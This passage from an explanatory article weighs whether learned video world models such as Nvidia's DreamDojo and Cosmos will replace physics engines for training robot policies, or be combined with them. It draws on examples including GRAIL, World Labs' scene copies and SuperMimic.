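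*VLA-Precision* (2026) argues for practising on the real robot anyway, because the sim-to-real gap still makes transfer unreliable. The learned simulators above also depend on real recordings. One of Zhou and colleagues' real tasks used 220 recordings, which would take almost nine hours of human work at 2.4 minutes each, the figure from the evaluation campaign described earlier. DreamDojo's human video might reduce the number of recordings needed for a new task, but testing that would require training a policy inside DreamDojo.

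## Will learned simulators replace physics engines or work alongside them?

Odyssey, a company that builds video world models, expects learned simulators to replace physics engines. In *The Dawn of a World Simulator*, Odyssey's Oliver Cameron (2025) points out that nobody can simulate a room from its elementary particles, so every engine keeps only the few rules that matter for one kind of problem. A rigid-body engine can't simulate weather, for example, and people have to write another specialised model for each new domain. A network trained on enough video could cover all these domains, and over time, Cameron writes, such a simulator "replaces many narrow, hand-built models".

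Many AI researchers find this plausible because of what Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, called "the bitter lesson" in a 2019 essay. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, he wrote, researchers spent years building human knowledge into their programs, but simpler methods that could use more computing power eventually beat those programs. A physics engine is built on human knowledge about friction and contact, whereas DreamDojo learns its rules from video. Fan thinks video generators are already repeating the pattern. "Physics emerge by predicting the next blob of pixels at scale," he said in the April talk that Sugi summarises.

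Sutton's examples don't clearly support learned video simulators, though. The programs that won at chess and Go still contained hand-written rules of the game. Their developers left out much of the human strategy and used computing power to search through positions or play millions of games. Training a policy in Isaac Lab is similar because people write the rules of motion and use computing power to find the strategy. The roboticist Kyle Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, accepts the bitter lesson for robots but still has "a high degree of confidence" in reinforcement learning inside conventional simulators built from real scenes. The comparison is limited because a physics engine's contact rules are approximations, unlike the exact rules of chess.

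### Does the right data grow as fast as video?

Fan expects first-person video to reach 10 million hours within a year if people come to record it without noticing, as Tesla drivers do. That would be more than 200 times the amount of human video in DreamDojo's training data. He also cites an Nvidia result in which a robot policy's error fell by about the same amount each time the amount of training video grew by a given factor.

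Simulators may not improve at a similar rate. In DreamDojo's shorter training runs, about 800 times as much video added only 0.10 dB. At that rate, 10 million hours would add less than another 0.1 dB on the In-lab set. This estimate may be too pessimistic, but nobody has published a better one for DreamDojo.

Most of that video also lacks action labels. Chris Manning, a computer scientist best known for work on language, helps lead Moonlake, a startup that builds interactive worlds on game engines. In Latent Space's interview *Moonlake*, he says that inferring actions from video is possible but very hard, and that nobody has really established that it works at scale. DreamDojo's latent actions partly address this problem. They improved its predictions, even though they also captured camera movement and outcomes.

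Robots record their own commands, but at Fan's figure of three hours per robot per day, recording 10 million hours in a year would take about 9,100 robots. Wearable devices can supply some of those hours without a robot. A person wears a copy of the robot's gripper, and the device records exactly how it moves. Fan expects this method to reach hundreds of thousands of hours, far fewer than he expects from plain video.

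Failures are harder to collect. *Cosmos Policy* (2026), which turns one of Nvidia's video models into a robot policy that also predicts what will happen next, gives an example with a resealable plastic bag. The model, when trained only on demonstrations, failed to predict that the robot would lose its grip on the bag's slider. It predicted the result more accurately after further training on the policy's own attempts. Those attempts have to come from a robot running the policy, and failures become scarcer as the policy improves. If it fails once in 100 attempts, the robot needs about 100 attempts to supply one example. A physics engine can simulate a thousand dropped oranges in seconds, although it only approximates how they fall.

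### A constant cost per frame

Another argument for replacement is that DreamDojo does the same amount of computation for an empty table as for a drawer with forty tangled objects. A physics engine slows down as the number of contacts grows, as Genesis did with the falling cubes. *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), from World Labs, the company led by AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, adds that scenes combining rigid objects, soft objects, fluids and cloth take orders of magnitude more computation to simulate than scenes with only one of them.

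DreamDojo does the same amount of computation for every scene, which is an advantage in crowded scenes but excessive for simple ones. It needs a 2-billion-parameter network even to show one block sliding across a table, which an engine can do with a few multiplications. The drawer scene has many more contacts that the network can get wrong, so achieving the same accuracy there may require higher resolution, another camera or a longer memory, all of which add computation.

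TensorWorld, a Chinese startup that opened in July 2026, has made one of the boldest claims to have overtaken physics engines. *打穿谷歌Genie4！成立4个月的中国黑马亮出“真”物理世界模拟器* (2026), a promotional article from 新智元, says the startup's model predicts the effects of a robot arm's movements and is meant to replace both real-robot data and conventional simulation, which it calls slow and unable to cope with soft objects. Judges compared the model's predictions with real recordings and preferred them 72.6% of the time to those of Nvidia's Cosmos 3 and 92.3% of the time to those of Google's Genie 4. But the test included only video models, so it can't show that TensorWorld's model beats a physics engine.

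Direct comparisons are rare, and the two most relevant ones disagree, with each team's own simulator coming out ahead. Jain and colleagues found that their engine-based simulator ranked policies better than a learned one, while Sharma and colleagues found that training in generated video usually helped a real robot more than training in a conventional simulator.

### Why some developers want to keep engines

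Explicit physics lets an engineer directly set the physical properties a robot trains with, such as how much a ball bounces. 虎嗅网's *从打球机器人看Physical AI路线之争* (2026) describes a humanoid that kept up rallies of more than 20 exchanges on a tennis court in August 2026. LATENT, the method behind it, trains the robot's whole body by reinforcement learning in a simulator. It varies the ball's coefficient of restitution, the share of its speed that remains after a bounce, from 0.71 to 0.79.

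The height of a bounce depends on the square of that number. With h for the height from which the ball falls and e for the coefficient, the ball rises to

h′ = e²h

if air resistance is negligible. A ball that falls from one metre therefore comes back up to between 50 and 62 cm. An engineer can check this range with a ball and a ruler, and change it for a different court. DreamDojo has no such number. To find out how high its tennis balls bounce, someone would have to generate videos and measure them, and to change the height, someone would have to retrain the model.

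The article bases the choice on how much work each approach takes. Gravity takes one line of code, so it makes little sense to train a network to learn it from video. Nobody can write down a good forehand for a humanoid with 29 joints, so it is easier to have a simulated robot learn one by trial and error. In the older systems, engineers used physics to calculate the robot's movements during play. Several newer ones use physics in the simulator and a network to control the robot, a version of the bitter lesson in which learning replaces the hand-written controller but not the physics engine.

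Moonlake's co-founder Fan-yun Sun makes a similar point about control in the Latent Space interview, where he says that gravity is much easier to change in code than in a learned model. He also sees 3D graphics as a way for people to specify the situations they care about. For the packing arm, an engineer could ask for 10,000 tables with one to twelve oranges, a fifth of them wet. Manning thinks that working with objects instead of pixels might reduce the data needed by five orders of magnitude. That figure is a bet, and Moonlake has as much of a stake in this side of the argument as Odyssey has in the other.

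Unlike DreamDojo, physics engines also supply contact forces and exact positions, even for objects hidden behind the gripper. Repeatability is a weaker argument for using engines, because DreamDojo should produce nearly the same video when given the same starting image, commands and random noise, while identical runs in Isaac Lab can end differently.

The best reply from supporters of learned simulators is Cameron's point that a physics engine has fixed assumptions, so an engineer can inspect only the numbers its designers thought to include. That works for a tennis ball, but few people know which numbers describe a ripe strawberry. Even good values don't guarantee good physics, since engines with matched settings still disagreed in the *PolySim* tests. Some learned simulators can also predict touch readings now.

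Policies trained partly in generated video have already performed better on real robots, so World Labs is too pessimistic when it writes that the output of models made to generate pixels "cannot be trusted to design a building or train a robot". The warning is still reasonable for tasks that require precise contact.

### An engine for motion and a network for pictures

Most of the practical work in 2026 combines physics engines with learned simulators. In Nvidia's Cosmos-Transfer, for example, a physics engine computes the motion and a video model makes the images realistic.

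For the packing arm, the engine would simulate the arm lifting an orange and produce a segmentation map for each frame, marking the pixels that belong to the gripper, the orange and the table. Cosmos-Transfer then generates a new video that follows these maps. The table can change from grey plastic to scratched wood, but the gripper's position in each frame matches the simulation, so the recorded motor commands still match the video. A policy can train on the video as if a camera had recorded it.

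*Physical AI for Intralogistics* (2026) gives the settings for one such project, which trained mobile robots to navigate an industrial site. The segmentation map had a weight of 1.0, a drawing of the edges in each frame 0.4, and a blurred copy of the frame 0.1. A strong weight on the map keeps the layout fixed, while a weak one on the blurred copy lets the model change colours and textures. The team then replaced each original frame with the new one, so that the recorded actions and labels remained valid.

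The choice of controls matters because the video model can still distort the scene. *Cosmos-Transfer1* (2025) reports that using several controls together preserved the robot's shape better than using one, and produced fewer visual artifacts. The method also works on real recordings. In *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI*, Nvidia's researchers used a later version to vary the images in teleoperated demonstrations, so that they could train a policy on new surroundings without recording the task again. According to *Randomize, Identify, or Dream*, the robot makers 1X and Skild AI both use Cosmos-Transfer.

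Repainting can't correct the engine's physics. If the simulated orange slips out of the gripper too easily, it will do the same in the repainted video. Somebody also still has to build the scene, though the textures no longer need much care.

In November 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced new Cosmos 3 models for interactive simulation, covering both approaches. *Cosmos 3 splits physics simulation from rendering* (O'Shei, 2026) explains that one model, Sim-Transfer, generates camera images while a conventional simulator computes the contacts. Another, Sim-Bimanual, works like DreamDojo and predicts video directly from 59 joint values. O'Shei considers Sim-Transfer far more reliable for testing policies, because small errors in Sim-Bimanual can build up from frame to frame, but he offers no measurements to support this. His judgement is plausible for rigid objects, but the ranking could reverse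 for the packing arm's soft bag if the engine simulates it badly.

### Generated motion, simulated contact

GRAIL uses a video model for a different purpose, to supply examples of what to do. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GRAIL*, describe how they trained a Unitree G1 to pick things up and climb stairs without any teleoperation. Fan and Yuke Zhu, who also lead DreamDojo, are among the co-authors. The method has four main steps:

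1. Software sets up a 3D scene with an object and a human figure that has the robot's proportions. Every size and position in the scene is known from the start.
2. A video generator such as Kling receives a picture of the scene and shows the person picking up the object. Xie and colleagues generate people because video models draw them better than robots.
3. Other networks track the person and the object through the video. An optimizer then adjusts both movements to fit the known scene, so that a hand which seems to touch an apple doesn't float five centimetres in front of it.
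4. A simulated G1 practises the movement in Isaac Lab, with 65,536 copies running at once on 64 GPUs, until it can follow it without falling or dropping the object.

The result serves as training material for a policy that uses only the robot's head camera and its joint readings.

Knowing the scene in advance made a large difference. Xie and colleagues tested whether a simulated human body could reproduce each method's movements under the laws of physics. With GRAIL's movements, the body and the object stayed close enough to their targets in 88.9% of frames, compared with 24% for the best of three earlier methods.

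The real G1 picked up familiar objects in 42 of 50 attempts and unfamiliar ones in 40 of 50. It never dropped the cube or the spray can, but it picked up the lint roller only half the time. It succeeded on stairs 90% of the time.

An error in the generated video does less harm here than it would in DreamDojo, where it would become part of the world in which the policy trains. If Kling shows an apple passing through a thumb, the optimizer may repair the movement, a filter may discard the recording, or the simulated robot may fail to copy it. However, Xie and colleagues need a 3D model of every object and throw away many sequences. Their training also runs entirely on contacts that Isaac Lab computes, so soft objects remain as difficult as they are for any physics engine.

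### Copies of real scenes

World Labs uses generative AI to make the scenes themselves. Its model Marble turns text, photographs or video into a 3D place. It outputs a version made of small coloured blobs for display, and collision meshes that a physics engine can use to compute contacts. This could save much of the work of building a packing table by hand, but World Labs warns that generated shapes can look right while having the wrong scale or intersecting themselves. If the sides of a bag overlapped, an engine would force them apart, perhaps violently enough to throw the oranges off the table.

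Earlier work suggests the general approach is sound. *Randomize, Identify, or Dream* reports that SplatSim, which uses such blobs to render objects in a conventional simulator, transferred policies to real robots with 86% success.

In July 2026, World Labs took over SceniX, a company that turns real robot tasks into simulations. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes how the team records the robot, its surroundings, the objects and a few demonstrations, and reconstructs them as an interactive scene. The team then runs the same commands in the simulation and on the real robot to check that the objects move the same way. Once they do, software can vary the lighting, clutter, friction and starting positions.

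Policies trained only in these copies ran on real robots for an hour at a time without help. They plugged and unplugged cables, routed a power cord around a refrigerator, moved test tubes, and picked single pencils and markers out of a pile. The range is impressive, since engines have traditionally handled cables badly. But World Labs doesn't report how many attempts failed, and a robot that misses a pencil can try again, so the hour-long runs don't establish a success rate. "Zero real-world training data" also leaves out the recordings that the team needs to build the copy.

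World Labs tested policy evaluation on a task where a two-armed robot passes a cube between its hands. It ran each checkpoint 2,000 times in simulation and 100 times in the real world, and both sets of results ranked the checkpoints in the same order. With a true success rate of 50%, the margin of error is about ±10 percentage points for 100 attempts and about ±2 for 2,000. The simulation can therefore separate checkpoints that a normal real-world test can't, provided its own errors are smaller than the difference between them.

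World Labs says that it combines several modelling techniques to suit each task, but it doesn't explain how much of the motion comes from equations and how much from neural networks. Its results are therefore good evidence that it can copy real scenes, but poor evidence about whether learned simulators will replace physics engines. Oreskovic (2026), in *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li*, reports that AMD, Nvidia's rival in GPUs, agreed in September to buy the company for $8.2 billion. World Labs (2026) expects the sale to close by the end of the year.

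The 3D World Simulator described earlier keeps an explicit 3D scene, as a physics engine does, but learns how the scene changes. Nobody has to write equations for cloth or rope, although each task needs its own robot recordings.

### An engine as the teacher

A learned simulator can also get its data from a physics engine. *SuperMimic*, a project from autumn 2026, trains a humanoid to copy human movements by alternating between the two. The policy first controls the robot in a standard physics simulator. A network then learns to predict the recorded motion, and the policy practises inside the network before returning to the simulator for more data. The network predicts the robot's physical state instead of video.

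The detour is worthwhile because the network is differentiable, which means that training can calculate how a small change in any command would affect the result. With f for the network, π for the policy and θ for the policy's weights, the motion follows

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, π(sₜ; θ))

If R is the score for a short run, the chain rule gives dR/dθ, the direction in which to change the weights θ. Ordinary reinforcement learning has to estimate that direction from many random attempts. Calculating it through a physics engine is often impractical because the forces can change abruptly if a foot touches the ground a millimetre earlier.

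After three hours of training on one H100, SuperMimic's policy exceeded the average score of SONIC, a leading motion controller that had trained for seven days on 128 smaller GPUs. After 9.8 hours on two H100s, it failed none of 129,514 movements, while SONIC failed 179. The policy also ran on a real G1. So training with a learned simulator can take much less computation than training in an engine alone, although DreamDojo's frame rates would suggest the opposite. But SuperMimic's network learned from a rigid-body simulator, so its physics can't be expected to be better than that simulator's. 新智元 also notes that its developers have tested it only on flat ground.

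*Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* (2026) takes a similar approach with a video model, Cosmos Policy. Planning software in a conventional simulator produces demonstrations of simple tasks, such as lifting a banana or opening a drawer, with random lighting, textures and camera positions. Cosmos Policy then trains on these demonstrations. The engine replaces the teleoperator, and the video model contributes what it learned about how the world looks.

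### What Nvidia does with its own simulators

Nvidia's actions are more consistent with combining learned simulators and physics engines than with replacing the engines. At a conference held by the investor Sequoia on 20 April, Fan presented DreamDojo alongside a method for turning phone scans into conventional simulations (Sequoia, *AI Ascent 2026*, 2026). GRAIL followed in June, the same month that *NVIDIA Isaac Sim* (2026) stated that Cosmos "complements" the company's conventional simulator. In this account, Isaac Sim provides the accurate physics and the digital twins, and Cosmos adds rare events and realistic variations.

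The November releases are more revealing because they show that Nvidia recommends a physics engine for practice. Docca introduced GR00T 2, a robot policy built on Cosmos, together with Isaac Lab 3.0, which includes software for improving policies such as GR00T through reinforcement learning. MicroAGI used it to train GR00T 2 to swap Ethernet cables, with Newton computing the physics. So seven months after Fan presented DreamDojo as a place for trial and error, Nvidia was showcasing a policy that contained a video model but was trained with a physics engine.

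Nvidia also seems to want hand-built worlds. Sun, who worked with Nvidia's researchers during his doctorate, says people there pay outside suppliers a lot of money for interactive environments.

The label "2.0" is misleading for now, because Nvidia is still extending physics engines to new tasks, including simulating cables and cloth, which were supposed to be their weakness. "A second kind of simulation" would describe the products better.

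However, Nvidia's spending can't show whether learned simulators will replace physics engines. The company sells GPUs to users of both, so it has little reason to choose. Its customers have built on Isaac Lab for years and would need support even if a better method existed. Cameron's prediction is also about what will happen over time, and DreamDojo was only nine months old when Isaac Lab 3.0 came out. Better evidence would be a team that had both kinds of simulator working for the same delicate task, such as the cable swap, and chose to train in the learned one because the real robot then performed better.
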